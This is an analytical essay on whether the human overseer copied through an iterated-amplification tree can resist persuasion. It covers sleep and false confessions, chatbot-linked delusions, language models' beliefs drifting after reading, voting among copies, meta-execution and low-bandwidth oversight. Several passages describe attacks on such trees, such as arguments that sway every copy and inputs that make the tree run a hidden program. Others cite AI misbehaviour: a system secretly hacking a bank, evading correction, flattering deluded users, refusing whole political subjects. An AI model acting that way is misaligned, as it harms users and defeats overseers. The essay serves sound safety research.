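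An overseer's resistance to persuasion may well be related to their other opinions. In the 2023 study, the sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, which seems like an excellent quality in an overseer. They also thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely. If the designers chose one of them and asked the tree to do research on AI safety, they would get that opinion as well as the resistance. New evidence might change it, since it is an opinion and not a value, but the sceptics still held it after 80 hours of contrary argument.

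A mismatch in values probably matters less when the questions are narrow and technical. An exemplar who cares somewhat too little about later generations could still be trusted to find an error in a proof. The mismatch matters more for questions like which discount rate to use, because the exemplar's priorities determine part of the answer and resistance to persuasion makes the mismatch permanent.

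### Could a resistant person still learn?

Someone who can't be argued into a bad idea may be just as hard to argue into a good one. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the sky. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading several other cranks helped, because their theories were just as convincing and couldn't all be true. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to ignore them and believe the professors.

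He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, and argues that it is often the right response. Bayes' theorem shows why:

odds after the argument = odds before × (chance of a convincing argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

Suppose a node gives a strange claim a 1 per cent chance of being true. If true claims like this come with a convincing argument 90 per cent of the time, and false ones only 9 per cent of the time, a convincing argument should raise that chance to about 9 per cent. But if false claims come with equally convincing arguments just as often, the argument is no evidence for the claim, and the node should stay at 1 per cent.

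The puzzle experiments give some idea of how often that happens. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found difficult, with an average accuracy of 47 per cent in a trial run. They found only limited evidence that advisers did better when arguing for the truth, and only among people who were already very confident of their answer. On hard questions, then, being convincing was a poor sign of being right. A large tree is meant for hard questions, so its nodes would often be in the position where Alexander recommends ignoring the argument.

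But a tree that ignored every surprising argument would be useless for research. Alexander concedes that only people without this defence can discover that something basic is wrong. The forecasting results show that caution can also lead people to underestimate change. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while specialists gave them 24.6 per cent. For an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

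The more cautious superforecasters did better on other subjects. Both groups underestimated the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram, but the superforecasters' median forecast of $4.50 was closer than the specialists' $3.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, so being hard to persuade seems to affect which mistakes a person makes more than how many.

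Choosing an exemplar who is stubborn about some things but not others would partly solve the problem. Alexander limits his own helplessness mainly to infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Similarly, an exemplar could accept whatever conclusion an argument about tunnelling costs supported, yet refuse to deceive the copy above because of anything read in the last few hours. The designers could teach this by giving the exemplar equally persuasive arguments for several ideologies that contradict each other. That seems better than looking for a generally stubborn person, but the tree still couldn't learn from a sound argument that its exemplar was wrong about something morally important. An argument about values may also look at first like an argument about costs.

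### A group in place of one person

One reason to use a group of researchers as the exemplar, instead of one person, is that members who reject a persuasive argument might outvote those who accept it. Copies of one person can't do this, because an argument that works on that person works on every copy.

Suppose the exemplar is a group of five that decides by majority vote, and a given argument has a 1 per cent chance of converting each member. If the members are independent, the argument converts a majority about once in 100,000 tries, which makes the group a thousand times safer than one person. But suppose the members trained in the same field and share assumptions, so that one in ten of the arguments that work on a single member would work on all five. Then the group fails at least once in 1,000 tries. It is still about ten times safer than one person, but nearly all the remaining risk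 comes from the members' shared training and assumptions.

The evidence on groups is consistent with this. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. A median works well when people make different errors, but it can't correct an error they share. Both superforecasters and specialists underestimated the chance of Olympiad gold, so combining their forecasts would not have produced a high estimate.

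A law student who commented on Alexander's essay gave a grimmer example. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the compulsory sterilisation of people whom the state considered unfit. The justices were able people with formal rules and time to deliberate. The student had read the legal and scientific arguments of the period and found them very convincing. The dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student thought wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether his religion led him to dissent or he was right by luck. Designers who wanted the most impressive legal mind of 1927 as their overseer would probably not have chosen him.

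This suggests choosing members who would object for different reasons, even if some of them look less impressive. The rules for discussion also matter. In the 2023 study, whether their peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups of forecasters. Members who hear each other's conclusions early may therefore change their minds together, so it would be safer for each to write down a judgement before the discussion starts. Medicine has a slower version of this protection. Alexander points out that doctors often disregard exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated and reviewed them, which is wise when many such studies are wrong.

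Using a five-person group would take more work, since the designers would have to vet five people instead of one, and every training example would take several people's time. The problem of identical copies would also remain. If the tree contains thousands of copies of the same group, an argument that gets past the group once will get past it everywhere. Putting different groups at different nodes would help, but the designers would then need to find dozens of resistant people with acceptable values, when they might have trouble finding one.

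## Is anyone resistant in every state of mind?

A red team would probably test candidates during working hours, when they were rested and expecting a trick. The same people might be easier to convert after a week of poor sleep or just after a bereavement. Almost anyone can fall for ideological rhetoric in some moods, so perhaps no exemplar is safe, however carefully chosen.

The philosopher who described adversarial questions agrees that almost all of us can cheer for a poor argument in our less serious moods. But the claim that all of us are always like that is much stronger. If the exemplar has a "research headspace", a serious frame of mind for professional work, the designers can record the exemplar only in that state. The system then learns how the exemplar thinks on a good day at work, not at a rally or during a family quarrel.

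This is a good reply, and it makes the search for an exemplar easier, because the designers no longer need someone who is hard to convert in every mood. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exemplar has a one-in-100-million chance of converting on any given question in a calm session and a one-in-1,000 chance in a bad one. If one recorded session in a hundred is bad, and the copies behave like sessions drawn at random, the average chance is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the bad sessions, so discarding them would make the system about a thousand times safer. But the designers would have to find almost all of them, because missing just one in a thousand would add as much risk as all the calm sessions together.

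### How much does tiredness matter?

Some of the best evidence on states of mind comes from research on why innocent people confess to crimes. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) had 88 students do computer tasks over several sessions and repeatedly warned them that pressing Escape could destroy data. Half the students then slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms, and the other half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked each student to sign a statement falsely saying that the student had pressed the key on their first visit. If a student refused, the researchers showed them the statement again and asked a second time.

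| | Rested students | Sleepless students |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 18% | 50% |
| Signed at the first or second request | 39% | 68% |

Students who signed reported much the same moods as students who refused, so bad mood doesn't seem to explain the difference. The sleepless students didn't simply fail to read the statement either, since only one person in each group failed a check that they were reading and understanding the material. Lack of sleep had the largest effect on students who tended to answer puzzles impulsively.

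Signing a false statement isn't the same as changing one's values. The students didn't know what would happen if they signed, and some may have signed just so they could go to bed. Still, the experiment comes closer to measuring bad faith than a survey about tax policy does, because the students signed a false record when someone in charge asked them to.

The rested students' results are the more worrying ones for the philosopher's reply. A quarter of those who refused the first time gave in when they saw the same statement again, without being offered a new argument. A careful researcher would presumably do better than an undergraduate earning course credit. But sleep only reduced the problem, so the researcher would have to rely on the research headspace for the rest of the protection.

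Milder tiredness can matter too. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (2016), Lo, Chong and colleagues gave people misleading information about an event and later tested their memory of the event. Adolescents who had spent only five hours a night in bed for a week, as many researchers do before a deadline, were more likely than well-rested ones to include the misleading information in their answers.

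The designers and the exemplar might both fail to notice that a session was a bad one. In their review *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, Krizan and Curran (2024) report that how sleepy people feel doesn't closely match how badly they perform. Asking the exemplar how sleepy they feel is still worthwhile, though, and takes only a few seconds. In Frenda and colleagues' experiment, students who rated their sleepiness at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale had 4.5 times the odds of signing, whether or not they had slept. The question would therefore catch some bad sessions, though surely not 999 in every 1,000. Krizan and Curran also call the experimental evidence on confessions preliminary, and nobody has established how tired a person must be before they give in.

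### Hard work, hunger and isolation

A copy in the tree can't lose a week of sleep, because it starts from the recorded state and works for only a few hours. But those hours may involve a lot of hard thinking, and that alone would weaken its resistance according to ego depletion, a well-known theory that self-control draws on a limited supply which runs down with use. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* uses the theory to explain why suspects confess after resisting for a long time.

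The theory has done badly in replications. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment on about 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. A later project with 36 laboratories found an effect only slightly larger. These experiments used short tasks, so they can't rule out that a full day's work has an effect, but they give little reason to fear that a few hours of concentration would leave a copy unable to resist persuasion.

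A study of Israeli parole hearings seemed to show the same thing outside the laboratory. Judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after a meal break. Newspapers concluded that hunger makes judges harsh, but critics replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, since prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. Favourable rulings also took longer, so judges may have avoided starting a promising case just before a break. Hunger may have played some part, but the study can't show how much, and the philosopher in the imaginary research wing would have food available anyway.

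Distraction may be a bigger problem than hunger. Psychologists in the 1970s found that distracting people while they listened to a message made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so, apparently because the listeners had fewer thoughts of their own about what they were hearing. This fits Bernard, Maio and Olson's finding that people defend their values by arguing back. The copy comparing transit costs has four other answers to read and a sum to finish, so it may not stop to argue with a remark about later generations. Its absorption in the work is part of the research headspace, and could be a weakness as well as a strength. (The people whose AI assistants argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks were busy too, though, and their views hardly changed.)

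The locked wing also isolates the researcher. *False Confessions* lists isolation among the tactics of accusatory police interviews, along with lying to suspects about the evidence. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes a "coerced-internalized" confession, in which police using this kind of pressure persuade an innocent suspect that they committed the crime. If people can lose confidence in their memory of what they did, they can presumably lose confidence in a moral principle too.

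But in these cases, isolation usually comes with other pressures. Krizan and Curran cite an analysis of proven false confessions in which interrogations lasted 16 hours on average. A copy works for a few hours, and nobody accuses it of anything. The cases show that an isolated person can come to believe something terrible about themselves under long, hostile questioning. An honest assistant's reply would be very different from such questioning.

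### Conversations that led to delusions

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described users of AI chatbots who came to believe that a chatbot was conscious, or that they had made a great discovery with its help. Nobody had interrogated these users or kept them awake in a laboratory. They became deluded while sitting alone, typing and reading replies to what they had just written, which is also how a copy of the overseer in the amplification tree spends its time.

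These cases seem to be rare, but nobody has a good estimate of how rare. OpenAI reported that 0.07 per cent of its users in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out in *Characterizing the spiral* that with more than 800 million weekly users, this is about half a million people. Many of them might have been ill without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't show how many people the conversations harmed.

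In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the medical notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 people, about one in 7,700, whose chatbot use had made a psychosis worse. The true number is probably higher, because a case counted only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and written it down. Bergson and colleagues think their figure agrees with OpenAI's, but the two are hard to compare because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of ordinary users in a single week.

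The number of these people who had no known vulnerability matters more for the choice of exemplar. The researchers classified only three of the 28 patients as previously healthy people in whom the chatbot had set off new symptoms. Although 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 24 had received outpatient treatment.

The survey *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gives a different impression. It collected 185 reports of harm, 102 of which clearly involved delusions. Only 32 per cent of all the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and only 6 per cent an earlier psychosis. The sources of the data probably explain much of the disagreement. A psychiatric hospital mostly sees people with psychiatric histories, while people with a surprising story are more likely to answer a survey, and their medical records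 can't be checked. Neither source can be used to estimate how likely a healthy person is to become deluded.

Some people who develop delusions have no known vulnerability. In August 2026, doctors described a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who developed delusions during intense use of ChatGPT. One case can't show that the chatbot caused the illness, and other doctors have warned that an apparently clean history may leave out lost sleep, drug use or a recent trauma. But the case is still a difficulty for the philosopher's reply, because the man had started using ChatGPT for his master's thesis, in something very like a research headspace. In the survey, too, 16 per cent of the people with delusions believed in a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery.

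Augustin and colleagues suggest that previously healthy people may develop such delusions because of ordinary weaknesses, such as confirmation bias and openness to social influence. A screening interview could rule out candidates with a history of psychosis, but any candidate who passed would still have some confirmation bias.

Fortunately, most of these people had far more exposure than a single copy would. Augustin and colleagues mention a man with no previous mental illness who talked to a chatbot for over 300 hours. They also summarise *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examined 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations, or about 20,000 per user. However, a hundred copies working three hours each would also spend 300 hours on a subject. No copy would remember all of it, but if each passed on its conclusions for the next to build on, the chain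 could develop an idea for as long as that man did.

The copies would also have to encourage each other for this to happen. In the chat logs, more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user too readily. A careful exemplar wouldn't flatter a colleague, but might sincerely agree with one who was a copy of themselves. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots using the transcripts of 18 people who had gone through delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of the spirals. But Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely than the older GPT-4o to challenge a delusional premise.

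### Would the calm state survive the reading?

If the designers record only calm sessions, every copy will be calm when it starts work on a question. But a faithful copy will also react to bad news as the exemplar would. If the exemplar would be horrified by a report that design B was a plot to clear poor families from their homes, the copy will be horrified too, and will finish its answer in that state.

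The philosopher offers the research headspace only as a defence against ideological arguments, and doubts that it would help against a credible threat. But ideological arguments and threats are less distinct than this suggests. Ideological writers often try to disturb the reader's calm by describing an emergency in which careful thought is self-indulgent or a form of complicity. A reader who accepts this has left the research headspace before learning what the writer wants from them.

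The earlier figures show how much this could matter. Suppose one question in 100,000 ends the exemplar's calm, and the copy then has a one-in-1,000 chance of converting. Over a billion questions, 10,000 copies would lose their calm and about ten of them would convert, roughly as many as would convert while calm. But the material that upsets a copy will often be the same material that argues for conversion. If one in ten of the upset copies converted, there would be about 1,000 conversions in a tree whose designers had recorded only calm sessions.

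The designers also have to decide what to do with recordings in which the exemplar starts calm and becomes upset. If they keep them, the system learns to become upset. If they discard them, it has no examples of how the exemplar handles disturbing material, and has to guess. The best approach is probably to show the exemplar some disturbing questions and keep the sessions in which the exemplar notices the effect and sets the question aside. The system could then learn to recover, at least from disturbances like those in the recordings.

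It might not do the same with unfamiliar ones. A commenter on the philosopher's essay made this point about the related idea of giving the exemplar a book of rules. A copy might meet stronger reasons to break a rule than any it saw in training. Some models would keep to the rule and others wouldn't, and the designers couldn't tell from the training examples which kind they had built. The philosopher agreed that a model would have difficulty inferring the right behaviour in such cases, and had come to think that the whole scheme depends on first solving inner alignment. The research headspace has the same problem. A model that has only seen the exemplar calm might learn that the exemplar is always calm, or only that the exemplar is calm about questions like those in training.

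### Do AI models keep to their stated values?

Nobody has trained a model on one researcher's calm sessions and then tried to unsettle it. But researchers have tested whether ordinary AI models stick to their answers after a long conversation or a lot of reading. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again.

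In one part of the study, models debated each other for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to answer. In the other part, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched the same subjects on the web, and answered 51 questions about politics. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed.

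| Model | After debate | After persuasion with facts | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

These numbers are much larger than the shifts in most experiments on people. Some of the changes must be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its political answers after web research, so noise alone can't explain the 13.5 per cent it changed after reading.

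The results for debate and persuasion look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose unsafe requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse, so a model might easily have decided differently on them. Second, a changed answer wasn't necessarily a worse one. Claude often refused the unsafe requests, and Geng and colleagues think this made it more likely to persuade its partner that a request was harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may have been towards caution.

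The models' actions changed as well as their words. In some tasks, each choice of a tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies something about eating meat. After a debate, Claude changed 40 per cent of these choices but only 25 per cent of its stated answers. This weakens any check that relies on asking a copy whether its values are still the same. In the persuasion experiments, stated answers changed within the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A copy that reads for an hour might therefore state new views early and act on them only later.

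Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text changed the models' answers. For a selection of conservative books and questions, reading changed 90 per cent of Grok 4's answers, and the figure was the same when they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. They conclude that the models responded to the text's general outlook rather than to particular information in it. However, the ten closest sentences on their own changed 77 per cent of the answers, so particular sentences were enough to have an effect. Perhaps the books repeat their outlook so often that a few sentences can convey it, even after 200 others are removed.

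It is hard to say what this means for a tree. These models date from 2025 and weren't trained to imitate one careful person. The leading models of late 2026 may be steadier. But nobody threatened these models or tried to trick them in the conversations, and the reading and web research involved no attempt at persuasion. If a model trained to imitate a steady researcher behaved even a little like these ones, it could drift away from the researcher's values during normal work, while the researcher reading the same material would not.

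A model does have one advantage over a tired person. In these experiments, the change came from the text the model had read, and the model itself stayed the same, so a new copy that hasn't read the text starts with the original values. That is why using several copies seems a natural remedy.

### When can copies outvote a lapse?

Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If many copies of him worked together, hardly any of the others would feel the urge that day, so they could overrule the one that did. He calls this reliability amplification. It doesn't protect against a clever argument for sabotage, because the same argument would work on every copy.

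Even rare lapses add up in a large tree. Christiano would address this by giving the same task to three copies, which discuss it and each propose an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of lapsing, and the two sound copies can always recognise a bad proposal. The group then fails only if at least two copies lapse together. Writing ε for the chance that one copy lapses, this happens with probability

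3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε²

With ε at 10⁻⁶, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹². This improvement depends on the lapses being independent. Suppose 1 per cent of lapses have a cause that affects every copy, such as an argument in the question itself. The chance of such a lapse is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸, and voting among the copies can't reduce it.

| Copies voting | Chance of failure if all lapses are independent | Chance of failure if 1% of lapses share a cause | Expected failures in a billion questions if 1% share a cause |
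|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | about 10⁻⁸ | 10 |

Even with the shared causes, three copies are still a hundred times safer than one. But going from three to five adds almost no safety, because in nearly all the remaining failures every copy agrees. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises the same issue about AI safety techniques, which developers increasingly combine in the hope that one will work where another fails.

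The figure of 1 per cent is invented, and the real share could be far higher. A reader of Christiano's proposal asked where random lapses would come from, since one would expect a copy to go wrong because of something it had read. If three copies start in the same state and read the same words, they differ only because of whatever randomness the model uses to produce its answers. If half of all lapses came from the reading, a vote of three would only halve the risk.

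The same reader noticed that voting raises the chance of failure on questions where a copy is more likely than not to fail. If an argument converts each copy with probability *p*, it wins a vote of three with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An argument that works one time in ten would win less than 3 per cent of the time, one that works six times in ten about 65 per cent, and one that works nine times in ten 97 per cent. So a vote protects the tree from arguments that rarely work on the exemplar, but makes those that usually work slightly more dangerous.

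Sound copies also find it harder to recognise each other when the question is about values. When several copies add up the cost of a tram line, there is one right answer, and a copy that gives a different one stands out. But sound copies might reasonably choose discount rates of 1.5, 2 or 3 per cent, so a copy that proposed 4 per cent for a bad reason might not look odd. Christiano describes an extreme case with 99 good answers and one bad one, where the copies choose at random and can't agree on which answers are good. No voting system could then get the chance of a bad answer below 1 per cent. He also assumes that the copies are about equally able. If they weren't, a lapsed copy might persuade the other two during the discussion.

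Taking every copy from the research headspace makes voting less useful, because it removes some of the differences between copies that voting relies on. An argument that worked only on an exhausted copy would lose a vote if the other copies were made when the exemplar was rested. If every copy is rested and serious, exhaustion is no longer a risk, but an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. The designers should still prefer the serious state, since a calm exemplar in the earlier example was 100,000 times less likely to convert.

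## Can the design protect a persuadable overseer?

Voting fails when the same argument would persuade every copy. For such arguments, Christiano proposed organising the work so that no copy reads the whole argument. He calls this security amplification, which means combining many cooperative copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The exemplar would then have to resist only very small pieces of an argument instead of every whole argument.

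### Splitting questions until they are safe

The proposal uses Christiano's measure of complexity, the number of bits it takes to come across a question by chance. Let *k*ₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. Suppose a group can keep splitting any question into simpler ones until it reaches basic questions, of complexity *k*₀, that nobody can split further. If *k*₀ is lower than *k*ₐ, the basic questions are too simple to contain an attack. An attack that would have worked on one person then fails against the group, because each member sees only a basic question. The designers can then build a group of groups, which is harder still to attack, and continue until no attacker could realistically find an attack that works.

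Christiano listed what has to be true for this to succeed:

- The designers have a procedure for splitting questions.
- They have a suitable measure of complexity.
- Every question above the basic level splits into strictly simpler ones.
- Every basic question is safe.
- A group behaves well if all its members do.

The argument that the basic questions are safe depends on his guess that 10⁸ of them would contain no attack. He found the last assumption "complicated and confusing".

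The assumption about simpler questions can be made precise. Suppose *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are all the larger questions that could lead to the subquestion *Q*′, and each larger question splits into *N* parts. Someone picking questions by Christiano's procedure picks a part of a larger question half the time, so

µ(*Q*′) ≥ (µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*

The subquestion is therefore simpler than its parent if the parent has less than 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of all the possible parents. With 16 subquestions, that is 1 in 32. Somebody who saw only the subquestion should have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing its parent, so the subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the parent.

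In a safe tree, questions have to reveal little about why they are being asked. "When did this happen?" passes easily, since it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. The earlier question about tram maintenance had 1,000 equally likely parents, so it discarded about ten bits and was five bits simpler than any of them. But a question about what the mayor's brother-in-law paid for the station land might have only ten likely parents, and the formula would then allow it to be up to 1.7 bits more complex than they are.

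### Understanding a sentence that nobody reads

In meta-execution, Christiano's procedure for splitting questions, messages contain text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the overseer. A copy sees the text but only a label for each pointer. It can open a pointer, start a new copy, or send a question that includes pointers it has never opened.

His simplest example is an overseer who goes wrong on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose an attacker sends the sentence "The mayor is not playing solitaire." The tree could handle it like this:

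1. The first node receives "the sentence with the list of words *w*", and leaves *w* unopened.
2. It gives each word to a different copy. The copy with "solitaire" can say that its word names a card game, but doesn't see the other words.
3. From the copies' replies, the nodes build the statement "*a* has the property *b*". The pointer *a* leads to the mayor, and *b* leads to "does not have the property *c*".
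4. The pointer *c* leads to "is now playing the game *d*", and only *d* leads to "solitaire".
5. A node that needs to know what follows from the sentence works with this structure, and gives any pointer it needs opened to a new copy.

The tree has now understood the sentence without any copy reading the dangerous phrase. A copy might still write the phrase by accident, so Christiano would have the copies vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation where the copies were likely to write those exact words despite the variation. He also considered an overseer who goes wrong just from thinking of the phrase, and who might complete it in their head after reading "not playing so".

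Arguments are harder to break into parts than phrases, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the argument is good. Christiano would have a node work out how to check whether conclusion *x* follows from premises *a* and *b* before anyone looks at the content of those statements. He also discussed arguments that pass every such check. When a judgement rests on a gut reaction, he would ask copies about many random variants of the case and treat their reactions as one piece of evidence. This might reveal the effects of order and wording that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. If copies received the cases in different orders and gave different verdicts, the node above could see that the verdicts were unreliable.

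Christiano published these ideas in 2016. In a note he later added to the essay, he said he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. He gave no reason in the note. A forum reader who later searched LessWrong found one passing mention of either idea in the previous three years.

### An overseer that fits in a table

Low-bandwidth oversight keeps the principle of small pieces by letting each node see only inputs from a limited set, though a node can pass along larger messages without looking at them. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that if the set is finite, someone could record what the overseer does with every possible input and replace the overseer with the resulting lookup table. A low-bandwidth tree can therefore do only what an enormous number of copies of that table could do together.

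This is an attractive property if the worry is persuasion, because if the exemplar answered every entry in good faith, no later argument can change those answers. The limit has to cover everything in a node's input, including earlier replies. But the exemplar couldn't fill in such a table personally. At 200,000 entries a year, 10⁸ entries would take 500 years, so a trained model would have to supply most of them.

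Under the same limit, a node can see about six pixels of a greyscale picture. Christiano thought a tree could still recognise a cat, and had played three rounds of a game to test the idea. In the game, two debaters disagree about a picture that the judge can't see. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and then that the left ear is pointy because two lines meet at 60 degrees. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily.

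A person recognises a cat at a glance, without any of these steps. Saunders concludes that low-bandwidth oversight no longer teaches AI to reason as humans do. Instead, the AI learns explicit methods of reasoning that people have to work out. Designers need to know in advance how to split tasks helpfully, what exactly makes a split corrigible, and how to approach philosophical questions too large for any table entry. A person who could read a summary of the transit question might choose a sensible discount rate without any theory of what we owe later generations, but a tree of tables would need something close to such a theory.

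### What small pieces leave out

Translators know far more than they can explain, and they can use much of that knowledge only when they read a whole sentence. If a tree splits the sentence into words, no node can use that knowledge. Christiano accepted this and proposed splitting tasks anyway, even if the resulting system had no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary. The system could still learn to consult outside experts safely.

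Wei Dai, a regular critic of the scheme on LessWrong, argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that helpfulness is the same kind of knowledge. To be helpful, a person builds a picture of the user, works out what the request means, and looks for an action that respects the user's morals and keeps the user in control. People can't fully explain how they do this. Someone who asks for the cheapest transit design presumably still wants fire exits, but a node that sees only "cheapest" and a list of prices may not realise that the request could be misunderstood. Dai expected such an overseer to be too literal and to miss ambiguities.

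Learning helpfulness from outside experts doesn't obviously solve the problem. If the system shows them large pieces of a problem, something in the material might corrupt them, and the system would then learn from corrupted people. If it shows them only small pieces, it won't get the understanding it consulted them for. Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano replied that Dai's standard for corrigibility was too demanding. Suppose a user asks an AI system to make some money, and the system secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The system would be incorrigible only if it had hidden the hacking to avoid being corrected, or had weakened the usual ways for people to correct it. He thought such behaviour would be easier to rule out because it takes a deliberate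 act. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against correction and gets better at understanding users as the tree grows.

Dai then asked why the design should use humans rather than a program, since nodes that can't use their natural understanding of people are "human transistors" carrying out steps that a program could. Christiano answered that such a program might be far too slow to run, and that amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. Even with small inputs, a person can also contribute more than a programmer could write by hand. Christiano agreed, though, that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguity, and called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection.

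Christiano's distinction seems right, but it implies a major drawback. A low-bandwidth tree removes some of the risk of bad faith but increases the risk of honest misunderstanding. That is worthwhile when people can see the mistake, since a corrigible system will let them fix it. The user would notice a missing fire exit, for example, but a discount rate that slightly misrepresents what the people of the city care about could go unnoticed for decades.

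### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

In 2018 Christiano offered a prize for convincing criticisms of his approach. One entrant pointed out that meta-execution can, in principle, carry out any computation a computer can. A tree could keep a program's memory behind one pointer and the program's current position behind another, with each node performing one harmless step. An attacker could then send an input that amounted to a program, and the tree might run it without any node noticing a problem.

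The entrant compared this to a known way of breaking into computers, in which an attacker makes the machine run fragments of its own code in a new order, without adding any code. Saunders added that limiting what each node sees, which helps protect the individual nodes, might also make it harder for the tree as a whole to detect such an input.

Nodes choose their steps to help answer a question, and running whatever program the input describes seldom helps, so the objection doesn't show that a real tree would behave this way. But it shows that a tree can act on an argument that has persuaded none of its members. In the transit example, one node might confirm that a developer owns the station land, another that such developers have evicted tenants before, and others that eviction is cruel and that a city should avoid cruelty. The top node might then reject design B for reasons that nobody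 had examined as a whole. That could be the answer an attacker wanted, even though every node had kept its values.

### Rules about what to refuse

Splitting questions is one way to keep dangerous material from the exemplar. The philosopher who described adversarial questions also suggested giving the exemplar a rulebook. During training, the exemplar would never run an unconstrained search through possible programs, and it would answer questions about politics, threats or bargaining with "unable to safely answer this question". The system would learn to do the same. The designers wouldn't have to foresee every dangerous argument, because they could rule out whole subjects.

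A commenter asked what this would do to moral and social progress, which is hard to separate from politics. If AI speeds up science and engineering but refuses to help with politics and ethics, people's power could grow much faster than their wisdom. The philosopher accepted this risk, arguing that people reason so badly about politics that the first system should stick to the technical work of building a better one, which could help with politics later. Christiano had similarly conceded to Dai that under his own approach, moral progress might fall behind other kinds because nobody can automate it.

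The commenter also pointed out that some of these questions will come up even if no one wants to study them. If a rival made a threat or offered a deal, the people in the lobby would have to respond without the tree's help.

Rules like these would work best for clearly technical questions, such as finding an error in a proof. They work less well for the transit question, because how much to care about later generations is a political question on almost any definition. A node that followed the rules would refuse to set the discount rate, and the tree couldn't determine which design was cheaper. It could instead report the cost at several rates and leave the choice to the city, which might be the best answer. A node also has to read a question before it can refuse it, so the rules can't protect it from messages that do harm as soon as they are read.

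### Splitting arguments among real people

In January 2020, the non-profit research organisation Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole (Ought, 2020). The experiment involved no machine learning. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each one that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and other experts chose quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw a single step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

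Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the larger arguments, the system rejected 24 of 25 false claims, even though people had built a case for each one. But it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on that choice. Under another reasonable rule, only 60 per cent of the claims the system accepted were true.

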